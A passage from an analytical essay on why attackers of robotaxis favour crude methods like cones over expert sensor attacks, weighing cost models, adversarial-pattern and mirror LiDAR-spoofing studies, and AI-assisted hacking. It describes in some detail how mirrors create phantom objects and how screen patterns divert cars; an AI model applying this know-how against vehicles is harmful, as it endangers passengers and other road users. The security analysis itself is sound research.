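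Simulations and physical tests agreed less well for the laser attacks by Nagata's team. The version that was stronger in simulation was the weaker one on the real robot.

### Tests in which the car reacts

Many experiments feed altered data to software and record its output. *AD²* (2026) calls these tests open-loop and insufficient. In a closed-loop test, the software's decisions move the car, which changes what its sensors detect next. The car may recover from an error as its view changes, or the error may grow as the car drifts further off course.

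Wang's group found that attacks could prevent detection more than 70% of the time and still have no effect on a complete driving system. *Experimental Evaluation of Security Attacks on Self-Driving Car Platforms* (Nguyen, Lee and Husain, 2026) cites this result as a reason to run closed-loop tests on real vehicles. The team used small research vehicles that steered with one camera and drove at 1 to 2 metres per second. They ran ten trials per attack, each with five seconds of normal driving and eight seconds under attack.

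Most of these attacks required the attacker to have already broken into the vehicle's software. The exception used a projector to cast false lane lines onto the ground. The lines changed the steering by an average of 0.27 on the software's scale, compared with 0.72 when the attacker replaced the steering commands directly. This confirms that a false marking can steer a moving vehicle, but this vehicle had no other sensor to check the camera against.

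In the trials, one attack also slowed image processing, a side effect that a test on stored images could miss. The attack used the vehicle's own computer to repeatedly recalculate small changes to the camera image. It changed the steering by 0.42 but cut the number of frames processed per second by 68.5%. A monitoring program could notice the slowdown even if the altered images looked normal.

The best way to address the problem of persistence is to adapt the attack to the car's response. In *Beyond Crash*, Sun, Li and colleagues (2026) simulated an attacker who drives ahead of a driverless car and displays patterns on a screen mounted on the back of the attacker's vehicle. A rear-facing camera records how the driverless car responds, and software changes the pattern if the car does not turn as intended. The attacker aims to lead the car to a different destination while it continues to obey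 traffic rules.

The attack succeeded on 34 of 39 simulated routes (87%). It worked against two driving programs, and the team also reports success with a small physical model car. This attacker can correct a pattern that isn't working, whereas a fixed sticker has to work from every distance and angle. Keeping the attack working as the car moves is therefore less of a barrier than tests of fixed patterns suggest.

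The attacker still has to stay in front of the car for the whole journey. To design the patterns, the attacker also needs either a copy of the car's driving program or a similar program that yields patterns that work on the car too. Both programs tested in simulation relied mainly on cameras, so the results do not show what would happen to a car that also used LiDAR and a detailed map. A robotaxi operator that tracks its fleet might also notice a car leaving its planned route.

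Mohan, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Real-Time Evaluation of Autonomous Systems under Adversarial Attacks*, used a full-size Audi Q8 at real junctions. They altered the numbers that the software used to describe the car and the traffic around it, which moved the end of the predicted path by up to about 8 metres. But the test was open-loop, meaning that the predictions never reached the car's controls, and the attack assumed that somebody had already got past the sensors and the software that interprets them. The result shows that the prediction software is fragile, but not that anyone could cause such an error from the roadside.

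### The missing tests on robotaxis

Little of this evidence comes from robotaxis in service. The four commercial cars had driver-assistance systems, and the team recorded what the cars' displays showed, not how the cars drove. The closed-loop results come from simulators and small vehicles. The barriers Zhang and colleagues describe, and the attacks designed to avoid them, may work differently in a Waymo.

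Independent researchers cannot easily find out whether these attacks work on robotaxis. Wang's team could borrow or rent ordinary cars and take them to an empty car park, but a passenger who orders a robotaxi cannot take it to a test site or inspect its sensor data. Incidents on the street would not settle the question either, because an outsider might not notice a failed attack and could mistake a successful one for any other needless stop.

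## Why ordinary attackers choose crude methods

A person can make cars miss a stop sign by putting a bag over it, covering it with a picture of another sign or knocking it down. *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (Gilmer, Adams and colleagues, 2018) compares these methods with computed stickers like those of Eykholt's team. Knocking a sign down takes no knowledge of machine learning, and it works from every angle and in any light. A sticker takes far more skill and effort, and may not work against a car's software, as Wang's team found.

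Wind also knocks signs down, so designers already have to build cars that stay safe when a sign is missing. If a robotaxi's stored map lists a stop sign, knocking the sign down may achieve nothing, but a sticker that hides it would fail for the same reason.

Gilmer and colleagues criticised more than fifty papers on defending image-recognition software, nearly all of which assumed that the attacker receives a random image and may change it only slightly. The team looked for a real product that an attacker could fool only with a change nobody would notice, and found no convincing example. People who illegally stream boxing matches, for instance, crop the picture or film a television screen to get past copyright software, because their viewers don't mind. An attacker who had to get past both a face-recognition camera and a guard would prefer a good disguise to patterned glasses that fool only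 the camera.

Stealth still has some value, and Gilmer and colleagues accept that a subtle attack may be easier to deny and may go undiscovered for longer. Suppose a road crew replaces a fallen sign after one day, but nobody notices a sticker for 30 days. If the sticker fools 6.67% of passing cars, the overall rate in that team's car-park tests, it misleads as many cars in 30 days as the missing sign would in two (30 × 0.0667). On these assumptions the sticker misleads twice as many cars as the fallen sign, but the attacker must be able to make one and be willing to wait. The sticker could also spare human drivers, whom a missing sign endangers too.

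### What real attackers have done

White-box attackers compute their patterns using gradients, which show how each small change to an input would alter a model's output. Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2022) searched the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported harms, for evidence that anyone outside research does this. In *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, they report finding no case that relied on gradients or on computed inputs.

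The team also obtained data from a security company whose software detects phishing pages, which imitate real websites to steal passwords. In July 2022 the software could not confidently classify about 9,000 pages. If attackers were computing ways to evade the software, some of their pages should have been among these. Apruzzese and colleagues found that the vast majority of the pages differed from the software's training data. They examined a small subset of the rest by hand and found tricks that attackers have used for decades.

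A 2021 contest gave a similar result. Entrants had to get phishing pages past a detector whose workings they could not see, in as few attempts as possible. The winning team needed 320 attempts and the third-placed team 608, and both relied only on what they knew about phishing. Researchers usually measure the effort of such attacks by counting attempts, but this is a poor guide to the time an attack takes. The third-placed team was the first to submit, and the winners were the last. Apruzzese and colleagues also reviewed 88 papers on attacking or defending machine learning, published at four leading security conferences between 2019 and 2021. Only three gave a cost in dollars, and none counted people's time.

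*You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* (Raff, Benaroch and Farris, 2023) examines eight well-known cases that others had presented as real or practical attacks on machine learning. Most came from a list kept by MITRE, a US research organisation. Three were academic experiments: copying a translation service, wearing a patterned hat to avoid face recognition, and defeating a voice check. In another three, outsiders found a weakness in a company's system and reported it. A seventh concerned Google's evidence that Microsoft's search engine was copying its results, which required no machine learning on either side.

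Only the eighth case was plainly a crime with a victim. Fraudsters obtained $77 million from a Chinese government tax office that used face recognition to approve invoices. They stole photographs and used deepfakes (realistic AI-generated videos) to pass as the people photographed. This took some technology, but it was more like the good disguise than the patterned glasses, because the fraudsters imitated real faces instead of computing a pattern to confuse the software.

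Raff and colleagues left out attacks that people carried out without computation, so their review cannot show how much more common crude attacks are. None of the eight cases involved a car. A newer paper on software that detects network intrusions, *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026), also states that there is no concrete evidence of real intruders using gradients, but it cites Apruzzese and colleagues rather than repeating the search.

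### Why most possible attacks never happen

In *Where Do All the Attacks Go?* (2011), Florêncio and Herley ask why most internet users seem to escape harm each year although so many have weak defences. They argue that many possible attacks don't happen because they would cost too much. Somebody who attacks millions of people needs a method that earns more than it costs across all of them, and cannot look for each person's weakest point. The usual reasoning that a defence is only as strong as its weakest point is therefore a poor guide to these attacks. For example, knowing the name of a customer's dog may occasionally open a bank account, but finding out the names of a million customers' dogs would cost far more than the names are worth.

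Let c be the cost of trying one target, q the chance of success and g the gain from a success. The attack pays only if q × g is greater than c. Suppose, with invented figures, that finding a customer's dog's name costs $5, that the name opens one account in 1,000, and that each opened account yields $2,000. The average gain is $2 per customer against a cost of $5, so the attacker loses $3 million on a million customers, even though 1,000 of them were profitable to attack.

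Herley (2016), in *Security, Cyber-crime and Scale*, concludes that an ordinary attacker needs either a method whose cost barely rises with the number of targets or an efficient way to find the few targets worth attacking. A laser attack on robotaxis meets neither condition, because someone has to set it up again for every car and the attacker earns nothing by stopping one.

The Denver man apparently wasn't after money, while Florêncio and Herley were writing about attackers who are. The comparison still helps if g stands for whatever the attacker values, such as publicity or revenge. When a cone and a laser both stop the car, g is the same, but q is probably higher for the cone and c is certainly lower. The inequality cannot predict how many people will attack robotaxis, because nobody can measure their anger.

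### Attackers who avoid new work

An attacker with a working method also has to decide when to replace it. Allodi, Massacci and Williams (2021), in *The Work‐Averse Cyberattacker Model*, assume that attackers will not build a new tool while the old one gives satisfactory results. Their model covers people who attack large numbers of computers through known software flaws. The number of machines that an existing tool can still reach after time t is

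N(t) = N × θ × e^(−λt)

where N is the number of machines, θ the share that has the flaw and λ the rate at which owners fix it. If owners fix 90% of the vulnerable machines in six months, λ is about 4.6 per year, and half of the machines are still open to attack after about eight weeks. Allodi and colleagues cite research showing that reaching 90% can take longer than six months, so an old tool may keep working for a long time.

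Building a new tool has a large upfront cost, like the development cost F in the earlier formula. That cost is worth paying only if the tool reaches enough machines that the old one cannot. A second flaw in the same version of a program usually adds no machines, because the first flaw already gives access to them. The model therefore predicts that mass attackers will use one flaw per software version, prefer flaws that are easy to exploit, and adopt new ones slowly.

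Allodi and colleagues tested this on two million attack signatures, which are traces of attempted attacks that the security company Symantec had recorded. They report that the data support all three predictions, and they cite earlier findings that attackers were using only about 100 of the 50,000 flaws in public databases. *The Work-Averse Attacker Model* (Allodi and Massacci, 2015), an earlier version of the work, used records from more than a million computers. It found that, for each software version, a single flaw accounted for the great majority of attacks, and that attackers kept a tool for about two years before replacing it. Both studies used Symantec's data, so they are not independent, and Symantec could record only attacks it recognised.

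The model fits coning well. λ is close to zero because owners can't remove a car's need to stop for people and obstacles. Someone who only wants to stop robotaxis may never need another method. A computed sticker, by contrast, exploits a software flaw that the maker can fix by retraining the sign reader, and the attacker then has to start again.

But being close to the target does not by itself make attackers lazy. In one of Allodi and colleagues' examples, criminals who attack chip-and-PIN bank cards, which requires physical access, have a small set of methods and update it rapidly. Unlike people who throw eggs at robotaxis, these criminals have a steady income to protect.

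### More flaws, but how many more attacks?

Attackers use only a small share of what researchers find, as recent figures on software flaws show. The number of publicly recorded flaws passed 100,000 in 2026, according to *2026 CVEs Pass 100,000* (Abdullahi, 2026). That was more than twice the total for 2025, but the share that attackers exploited stayed near 1.4%, according to figures from the security firm VulnCheck in Clubic's *Twice as many security flaws recorded in 2026 as in 2025* (2026).

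The steady percentage of flaws that attackers use supports the work-averse model less than it first seems to. If the total number of flaws doubles and the percentage stays the same, attackers are using about twice as many flaws. If they had no need for new tools, the percentage would have fallen.

Growth is slower in other VulnCheck figures. The firm identified nearly 500 exploited flaws in the first half of 2026, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Just 1% of AI-Discovered Vulnerabilities Exploited in the Wild, Research Shows*. It identified 884 in all of 2025, so the pace rose by about an eighth. These counts include flaws published in earlier years, so they are hard to compare with the 1.4%. Attackers had exploited 14 of the 1,061 flaws that researchers found with AI's help, or 1.3%, which is about the same rate as for other flaws.

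Some attackers are also much faster than the model predicts. Attackers were already exploiting about 29% of the 884 flaws in 2025 by the day they were officially published, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Zero-Day Exploits Surge, Nearly 30% of Flaws Attacked Before Disclosure* (2026). The share fell to about 23% in the first half of 2026, but the median time from publication to known exploitation also fell, from 120 days to 80.

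A new paper on deceiving LiDAR is therefore weak evidence that anyone will soon try it on a street. But publishing more attacks can still lead to more real attacks, even if attackers ignore nearly all the published methods.

### What different attackers need

The best method depends on what the attacker wants. The ratings below are judgements, and one person may have several motives.

| Attacker | Visibility | Stealth | Distance | Scale | Method this favours |
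|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Protester | Essential, because the aim is publicity | Unimportant, except to hide a face | Unimportant | Useful | Cones, blocking a street, ordering many cars |
| Angry passer-by | Unimportant | Useful for avoiding arrest | Unimportant | Unimportant | Whatever is at hand, such as eggs or a kick |
| Thief | Harmful | Useful until the thief has left | Unimportant, because the thief must reach the car | Unimportant | Stopping the car in person |
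| Extortionist | The operator must believe the threat | Essential for hiding identity | Important | Important | Remote attack on the fleet or the company's computers |
| Competitor | The failure must be public but not its cause | Essential | Useful | Important | Something that looks like the car's own mistake |
| State | Depends on the aim | Usually important | Important | Important for disruption, not for a single target | Remote attack, or a long-prepared attack on one vehicle |

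A protester needs people to notice the attack. If Safe Street Rebel had stopped cars with an invisible laser instead of cones, the cars would have seemed to malfunction. An angry passer-by acts on the spot and has no time to prepare.

No thief, extortionist, competitor or state appears in the street incidents in San Francisco, Denver, Phoenix and Los Angeles, so the last four rows are based on reasoning about what such attackers would need. Even for these attackers, an expert attack on the sensors is rarely the obvious choice. An extortionist might do better to lock a company's office computers. Raff and colleagues similarly argue that criminals use ransomware against hospitals because fooling a hospital's machine-learning software would take more effort for less reward.

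### When an expert attack is worth the effort

The simplest reason to avoid using a cone is to keep the attack deniable. A competitor caught blocking robotaxis could lose far more than it gained, so the punishment term in the cost formula would outweigh the saving on materials. But a deniable attack can still be technically simple, as Wan's team showed in its tests with cardboard boxes.

*The Plight of the Targeted Attacker in a World of Scale* argues that spending effort on individual victims is worthwhile only if their value is both visible and concentrated in a few people. Wealth is concentrated in this way. According to the paper, fewer than 2% of people in the US have above-average wealth. Somebody who attacks robotaxis at random will mostly encounter passengers who don't justify much preparation, but an attacker who knows which car a particular person is in may be willing to prepare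 for months.

*Beyond Crash*, the study in which a screen on the car ahead steers a driverless car to another destination, is about victims of this kind. Sun and colleagues suggest three uses for the attack:

- taking a passenger who does not know the city to an unsafe place
- bringing a vehicle that carries cash to the attacker
- secretly diverting a politically sensitive vehicle

A crude attack could stop any of these vehicles, but the attacker would not control where, and the people inside would notice. Diverting the vehicle lets the attacker choose the place and delays the moment when the people inside realize something is wrong. The simulated cars followed traffic rules fairly well while under attack. They ran no red lights, although they did not stop for a full second at two of five stop signs.

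The attack became less reliable on longer routes. Across the two driving programs, it succeeded in 25 of 26 runs with one junction, 23 of 26 with two and 20 of 26 with three, which implies roughly a 92% chance of getting through each junction. If that rate stayed the same, a diversion through ten junctions would succeed only about 43% of the time (0.92¹⁰). These figures may underestimate the attack, since simulator crashes caused some of the failures. The attack also failed in some simulations of heavy rain, which blurred the pattern on the screen.

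The physical evidence is much more limited. The team used small model cars indoors, with a phone as the screen, and showed that the patterns could turn the following car left or right in a planned sequence. They did not steer a full-size car to a chosen address. The attack's purposes are also only proposals. A passenger may notice the wrong route, and a van full of cash may carry a guard who can call for help. Most robbers would still find it easier to stop the car in person.

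Crude methods do worst when the attacker wants to affect many cars at once. Stopping 50 cars near Coit Tower took about 50 people, and stopping 500 would have taken roughly 500. A remote attack like the 2015 Jeep takeover does not have this limit. Altered signs and road markings also work on every passing car that has the same weakness, without the attacker being there, but so does a fallen sign. Wanting to affect many cars is therefore, by itself, a reason to prefer a remote attack but not a computed sticker.

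Attackers usually need scale to make a profit, but extortionists may not. Suppose, again with invented figures, that an extortionist estimates a one-in-five chance of receiving $2 million. The expected gain from a single threat is $400,000, which would cover $200,000 of development and leave $200,000 to set against the risk of prison. The attack would only have to work well enough to convince the operator to pay.

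Raff and colleagues expect attacks on machine learning to become more attractive as companies close the easier routes. They consider governments and banks to be at particular risk already, because states have the resources to try many methods at once and a successful attack on a bank pays well. They also include companies that supply models to many customers, because a criminal who corrupts one supplier can reach all its customers. A driving program installed in several makers' cars would be a similar target.

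### Attacks that nobody noticed

An incident database contains only what people recognise and report, so the absence of known expert attacks is good evidence only if somebody would have noticed them. Apruzzese and colleagues asked "Do real attackers compute gradients?" on a closing slide and answered that they could not prove it yet.

Companies may not know how likely they are to notice an attack. Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues (2023), in *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security*, surveyed 271 people who work with AI, about 9% of them in the car industry or its suppliers. Respondents rated how likely they were to notice an attack on a scale from 1 to 100. The answers clustered around 50 in a way that suggested guessing, and the team could not use them.

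Expert attackers may also be rare partly because few systems give them the access they need. In the same survey, only 4.1% of respondents said that outsiders could both submit inputs to their system and access the model itself, as a white-box attack requires, while 34.6% said that outsiders could submit inputs, whether or not they could access the model. Robotaxis are unusual because anyone on the pavement can put something in front of the cameras, but nobody outside the company can see how the software interprets it.

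Official records can miss attacks. In November 2026, for example, VulnCheck set up decoy copies of OpenEMR, a widely used medical records program, after publishing a batch of flaws in it. Baines (2026), in *OpenEMR Electronic Health Record Platform Under Siege*, reports that attackers began exploiting five of the flaws within 24 hours. The decoys recorded more than 1,000 attacks in 23 days, yet none of the flaws was on the US government's list of exploited flaws. The attackers were still selective, using six of the more than 100 OpenEMR flaws published that month and two older ones.

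If each attack has a probability d of being noticed, independently of the others, then the probability that all k attacks go unnoticed is (1 − d)^k.

| Chance of noticing each attack | 20 attacks, none noticed | 100 attacks, none noticed |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 82% | 37% |
| 5% | 36% | 0.6% |
| 50% | 0.0001% | Practically zero |

If operators notice one expert attack in 20, a record with no detected attacks makes 100 past attacks very unlikely but leaves 20 quite possible. If they notice one in 100, the same record rules out neither number. Nobody has published an estimate of this detection rate, d, for robotaxis. It must be much higher for crude attacks, because a cone is still on the bonnet when the roadside crew arrives and a slashed tyre has to be replaced. A brief false LiDAR signal may leave a trace only in the sensor data, so the operator would notice it only if it kept that data and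 had a reason to examine it.

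## How attacks become cheaper

A cone costs so much less than an expert attack that ordinary attackers have little reason to change methods. But an expert attack can become cheaper after somebody invents it. Its cost per use is F/n + v + pL, where F is the development cost, n the number of uses, v the materials and time for each use, and pL the average cost of punishment. Published papers, ready-made tools and larger fleets mainly reduce F or spread it over more uses. They have less effect on v, because somebody still has to get near the car, and little or no effect on pL.

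### Published methods and code

Anyone who reads about an attack learns that it is possible and roughly how to do it. This lowers F because they need less time, expertise and knowledge than the inventor did. For example, Breier and Hou's score for copying a published chip attack is less than half their score for inventing it.

A paper that leaves out details saves the reader less work. Wang's team rebuilt three road-sign attacks without the original code, but it could consult the inventors, which a criminal could not easily do. Someone with the code could skip the rebuilding but would still have to print the sign and put it up, with no guarantee that it would fool the car.

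The value of published details is easier to measure for ordinary software. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) describes an experiment in which an AI agent based on GPT-4 exploited 87% of a set of public but unfixed flaws. GPT-3.5, open-source models and commercial scanning programs exploited none of them. According to TechRadar's *Agentic attacks demand agentic defenses*, the agent worked from official descriptions of the flaws, so it didn't have to find them itself. In a follow-up study, teams of agents also exploited unpublished flaws.

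A security update can also reveal the flaw it fixes. Google's investigators found a server on which AI agents compared a program's code before and after an update, worked out which flaw had been fixed, and attacked systems that had not installed the update. The targets were mainly French media, education and entertainment websites, according to *Google phát hiện cuộc tấn công hoàn toàn tự động bằng AI* (2026), an account of the findings in the Vietnamese newspaper Báo Hà Tĩnh. Attackers could use a car maker's update in the same way to target cars that have not yet installed it.

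### Cheaper equipment

If lasers or radio equipment become cheaper, F falls, unless each use destroys the equipment, in which case v falls. The best-documented saving on equipment, however, came from knowledge. After developing its radio-wave attack on a LiDAR, Jin's team could repeat most of it with far cheaper equipment because it knew by then what it needed. Prices had not fallen in the meantime.

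Cheaper equipment alone may not make an attack much cheaper. Suppose, with invented figures, that the laser attack costs $200,000 to develop, of which $50,000 goes to equipment and the rest to wages. Halving the price of the equipment would reduce the total by only 12.5%, to $175,000.

### Mirrors instead of lasers

An attacker can save far more by finding a simpler method with the same effect. In *Seeing is Deceiving*, Yahia, Alla and colleagues (2025) used flat glass mirrors costing about $60 in total to make a LiDAR miss a real object and detect objects that were not there.

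A mirror redirects the LiDAR's own pulses, so the attacker doesn't need the precise timing of a laser attack. The attacker can hide an object by placing a mirror in front of it to reflect the pulses away, for example towards the ground. A wooden board would also hide the object, but the LiDAR would detect the board.

To create a false object, the attacker angles the mirror so that pulses bounce off it, hit another surface and return the same way. The LiDAR calculates positions as if each pulse had travelled in a straight line. If the mirror is 5 metres from the LiDAR and the other surface is 3 metres from the mirror, the LiDAR reports an object 8 metres away, behind the mirror, where the road may be empty.

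The researchers tested the attacks in a closed car park and on an adjoining road on their campus, using a Kia Soul EV with an Ouster LiDAR on its roof and the open-source driving system Autoware. To test whether a mirror could hide an object, they put a traffic cone 4 metres in front of the stationary car and a mirror between the two. The cone disappeared from the LiDAR data at every mirror angle they tried, and Autoware marked the space as free. They did not let the car drive itself towards the hidden cone, so the test does not show that the car would have hit it.

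They did let it drive itself towards false objects, at 8 km/h (5 mph) with a safety driver on board. Autoware labelled the phantom "unknown" when the mirror was small. With larger mirrors, it reported a car with 65% and then 74% confidence. The Kia stopped for these phantoms, sometimes well before a turn and sometimes abruptly when the phantom appeared only a few metres away. Yahia and colleagues describe what happened "in every successful attack", so the results do not show how often the attacks succeeded.

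In a simulator, the driverless car braked from over 25 km/h (16 mph) to a stop in about a second, and the car behind ran into it. This happened with all three mirror arrangements the team reports. The collision depended partly on the basic rules that controlled the following car, and a more careful driver might have left enough room.

Speed may seriously limit the attack on a real street. Yahia and colleagues fitted a formula to their measurements to predict where the phantom appears, and it implies that the phantom lasts for only 2 to 3 metres of the car's approach. At 8 km/h the car takes just over a second to cover that distance, and its LiDAR, which scans ten times a second, records the phantom 10 to 14 times. At 40 km/h (25 mph) it would record the phantom only two or three times, which may be too few for a tracker to accept. The attack therefore seems better suited to junctions, where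 cars turn slowly.

The phantom car also exists only in the LiDAR data, so a camera pointed at the same place would not show it. The detector in these tests used LiDAR alone. Yahia and colleagues argue that software may brake even if the camera shows no car, because a camera can miss a real object in the dark, but they did not test this on a vehicle that combined several sensors. They tested one family of LiDAR, in clear, dry weather.

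The attacker doesn't need access to the car's software or any electronics, but must know roughly where the LiDAR sits, which way the car will go and where the reflected pulses will land. Turning a mirror by one degree turns the reflected beam by two, which moves it about 35 centimetres at a point 10 metres away. The researchers set their mirrors on adjustable stands and avoided very windy days. An attacker would have to place the mirror before the car arrived, without being able to check the LiDAR data, and hope that nobody moved it.

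For someone who only wants to stop a robotaxi, a traffic cone is still better than a mirror. Mirrors are more useful for hiding an obstacle, which a cone cannot do, or for making a stop look like the car's mistake.

### Kits, resale and videos

A ready-made tool lets people use an attack without understanding it, so each new user needs less expertise and time. The Tesla key-copying device that Pickford's team rated is one example. The tool's maker still has to pay for development.

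Tools for breaking into computers have spread this way. Security testers developed frameworks such as ARTEX, in which several AI agents search a network for weaknesses, and criminals then adopted them. The security firm Infrawatch found 10,848 services running such frameworks on 8,105 machines, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Shares Guidance to Tackle Agentic Threat From ARTEX-Like Tools*. Some of these machines may belong to legitimate testers rather than attackers.

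If the maker sells the tool, the buyers share F. According to TechRadar, which cites a 2025 report by Anthropic, criminals with little technical skill used Anthropic's AI model Claude to write ransomware and sold versions of it for $400 to $1,200. Ransomware locks a victim's files until the victim pays, so a buyer can hope to earn the price back, but stopping a robotaxi earns nothing. At the $5 per use assumed earlier, $400 would pay for coning a robotaxi 80 times. A kit for stopping robotaxis would therefore probably find few buyers unless it did something a cone cannot.

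Videos spread a method for free, but they work best when the method is simple. Safe Street Rebel's video showed viewers where to put the cone, which was all they needed to know. A video of a laser attack would show that it worked, but not how to build and aim the equipment. Viewers may also conclude from a video that they won't be caught, even if the actual risk is unchanged.

A widely known method can stay in use for years. *Hyundai & Kia Thefts Were Not Just for Kia Boys* (Walford, 2026) reports a forecast that thefts of the most vulnerable Kia and Hyundai models in Los Angeles will stay above normal until at least 2042.

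### More cars of the same kind

An attack that works on one Waymo probably works on others with the same sensors and software. The company's fleet has roughly doubled since October 2025, so an attack developed once now has about twice as many potential targets. Using it more often would reduce the development cost per use (F/n), but not the cost of carrying out each attack. Coning has no development cost to spread, so a larger fleet helps the person with the cone only by shortening the wait for a robotaxi.

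Cars from different makers can share a weakness too. Chip.pl's *Najsłabszy punkt nowoczesnego auta. Nie znajduje się w samochodzie* (2026) notes that competing makers install the same computer chips, so a flaw in one chip maker's software can expose hundreds of thousands of vehicles. It also cites a Swedish study of 413 flaws in vehicle software from 2022 to 2024, which found that the share of flaws in phone apps, web services and cloud systems had nearly tripled in a decade.

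Shared weaknesses matter most in attacks over a network, because v is small and one attacker can reach many cars. In *A BYD Shark 6 Hack Shows the Risks of Connected Cars*, Paganini (2026) describes a recent remote hack that gave control of a vehicle's lights, audio and cabin surveillance.

### Scoring a laser kit

The first laser attack on a particular LiDAR scored 37 points on the car industry's scale, where more points mean more effort. The table gives scores for a hypothetical attacker who buys a tested kit with instructions, and for a person who copies the mirror attack from the published paper. The scores are again illustrative judgements.

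| Factor | First laser attack | Hypothetical laser kit | Copied mirror attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elapsed time | 17 | 1 | 4 |
| Expertise | 6 | 3 | 3 |
| Knowledge of the target | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Window of opportunity | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Equipment | 7 | 4 | 0 |
| Total | 37 | 12 | 11 |
| Feasibility | Very low | High | High |

The buyer of a kit needs up to a week to learn to use it and choose a place, and some technical skill to set it up. The instructions cover everything the buyer has to know about the LiDAR. The equipment counts as specialised instead of bespoke because it can be ordered. Access still gets 4 points because the kit does not make the car easier to reach.

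Time accounts for 16 of the 25 points saved. If the buyer needed two weeks instead of one, the total would rise to 15 and the rating would drop to "medium". The same would happen if the seller had to make each kit to order, because the equipment would count as bespoke again.

The mirror attack scores about the same as the kit even though nobody has packaged it. Copying it scores 4 points for time, since finding a suitable corner and practising with the mirrors could take several weeks, but mirrors count as standard equipment. The mirror attack and the kit are both in the same "high" band as coning, although coning scores only 1. The scores leave out the price of the kit.

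### What AI tools change

AI has already made some attacks on computers cheaper. On 24 November 2026, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reported "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. Attackers had combined ready-made frameworks with cheap open models or illegally resold access to commercial models (Johnson, 2026, *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks*). Their attacks were faster, cheaper and more persistent, but they exploited no new weaknesses. Good security practice would have prevented nearly everything the agency had seen.

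The agency added that these tools offered "no new capability" beyond what a typical attacker could already get (Martin, *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks*, 2026). Its annual review, published three weeks earlier, had similarly found that none of the AI use it had observed in real attacks made a new class of attack possible (techUK, *AI didn't create the weaknesses, it's revealed them*, 2026).

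A familiar type of attack can become a bigger problem when it takes less skill to carry out. Johnson describes an attacker who chose a healthcare organisation in Argentina and asked an AI agent to find a way in, without saying how. After 90 minutes, the agent had found and exploited a familiar type of flaw in the organisation's systems, which the attacker no longer needed the skill to find.

The models are also improving quickly. In tests by the security firm Forescout, 93% of AI models failed to write a working exploit in 2025, but half could do so in 2026. Infosecurity Magazine's *Commercial AI Models Show Rapid Gains in Vulnerability Research* (2026) reports that the open model DeepSeek 3.2 could handle basic tasks and that all the test tasks cost less than $0.70. Forescout also used AI to find four previously unknown flaws in a widely deployed program, one of them in code its analysts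 had already checked by hand.

Australia's cyber security agency has warned that it is no longer safe to assume hostile actors will be many months behind the best models, according to iTnews' *UK cyber security agency warns of AI-driven 'patch wave'*. In December 2026 the British agency, the NCSC, published a stronger warning of its own, *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response*. The NCSC's November statement described attacks it had already seen, which may lag behind what the newest models can do.

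AI could reduce the time, expertise and knowledge needed to attack a car's sensors. It could explain a research paper, rebuild missing code or search a simulator for a good place to put a mirror. Suppose that, with AI's help, a proficient attacker could develop the first laser attack within a month. The score for time would fall from 17 to 4 and the score for expertise from 6 to 3. The total would be 21, which still rates "low", because the attacker would still have to build the equipment, get near the car and learn some unpublished details of the sensor.

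Testing is also slower in the physical world. An AI agent attacking a website can try thousands of variations and see each result in seconds. Someone testing a laser has to set it up, wait for a car and watch what it does, and risks being noticed each time.

In the earlier example, which used invented prices, the laser attack would still cost four times as much as coning even if AI cut its development cost to zero. AI also wouldn't reduce the risk of arrest for someone standing beside a robotaxi full of cameras.

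### What AI has done with cars

The evidence specific to vehicles comes mostly from tests of car software. In *GARAGE*, Pi, Lee and colleagues (2026) asked eight AI models to work out how someone could hack a car. They built a database of 12,786 known software flaws and 140 security incident reports, and chose four well-documented hacks as test cases, including the 2015 Jeep takeover. For each test, they removed that hack from the database and left the car's name out of the question. Each model then proposed a chain of steps from getting into the car's systems to controlling the car. The team ran each model ten times on each case, for a total of 320 runs.

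One of the team's scores measured whether a chain would work in practice, giving no points for any step after a broken one. On this measure, the three commercial models averaged 59 out of 100 and the five open ones 39. The models were good at the beginning and end of a hack, finding an at least partly valid way into the car in 95% of runs and a way to affect its functions in 99%, but a way to run the attacker's code on the target in only 15%. One step in the Jeep hack depended on how that particular car stored its files, and none of the 80 attempts got it fully right.

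Each run cost less than ten cents. This makes planning much cheaper, but Pi and colleagues conclude that an expert still has to supply the details of the target. Much stronger models have come out since and may be able to work out more of those details themselves.

The scores also need some caution because Claude 4.5 Sonnet graded all the answers, including its own, and got the highest average. The models did about as well without the database, so some of their success may have come from remembering published hacks.

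AI can also help find new flaws. For *CyberLLM* (2026), Petrovic, Jeddou and colleagues planted 47 flaws in nine pieces of car control software. A conventional checking program found 34% of them, and adding AI raised the figure to about 70%. They built the system for defenders, but it also writes and replays attacks for testing. An attacker with a copy of a car's code could use AI in the same way, although outsiders rarely have a robotaxi's code.

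There is less evidence about sensors. Zhang and colleagues tested whether language models could produce their diagrams of how a sensor error reaches the brakes, and saw potential for automating the work. Such a diagram could help an attacker choose a method, but not build or aim anything. There seems to be no public report of anyone using AI to attack a driverless car's sensors in the street.

Industry figures do not supply the missing data. The security company Upstream analysed 494 publicly reported incidents from 2025 involving vehicles and related services. Attackers worked remotely in 92% of the attacks, and 86% of those remote attacks, or about 79% of the total, required no physical proximity. The figures come from *Ransomware Attacks on Automotive and Smart Mobility More Than Doubled in 2025* (2026), a press release that promotes Upstream's products. The company's chief executive says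 that AI is making attackers faster, but the release does not give the number of incidents in which attackers used AI.

Many of these incidents were data breaches or ransomware attacks on companies, so they are weak evidence about sensor attacks. They do show that AI is likely to lower costs first for attacks on an operator's computers or a car's network connection, which can be carried out from anywhere. To deceive a LiDAR, an attacker has to put a device or an object near the car.

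### Too few prices for a learning curve

If attack costs fell at a steady rate, car makers could predict when an expert attack would come within reach of ordinary offenders. Economists describe steady falls in production costs with a learning curve:

C(x) = C₁ × x^(−b)

C₁ is the cost of the first unit, C(x) is the cost of unit number x, and b determines how quickly the cost falls. Each time x doubles, the cost falls by the same percentage. If it fell by 20% with each doubling, the 1,024th use of an attack, after ten doublings, would cost about 11% as much as the first (0.8¹⁰).

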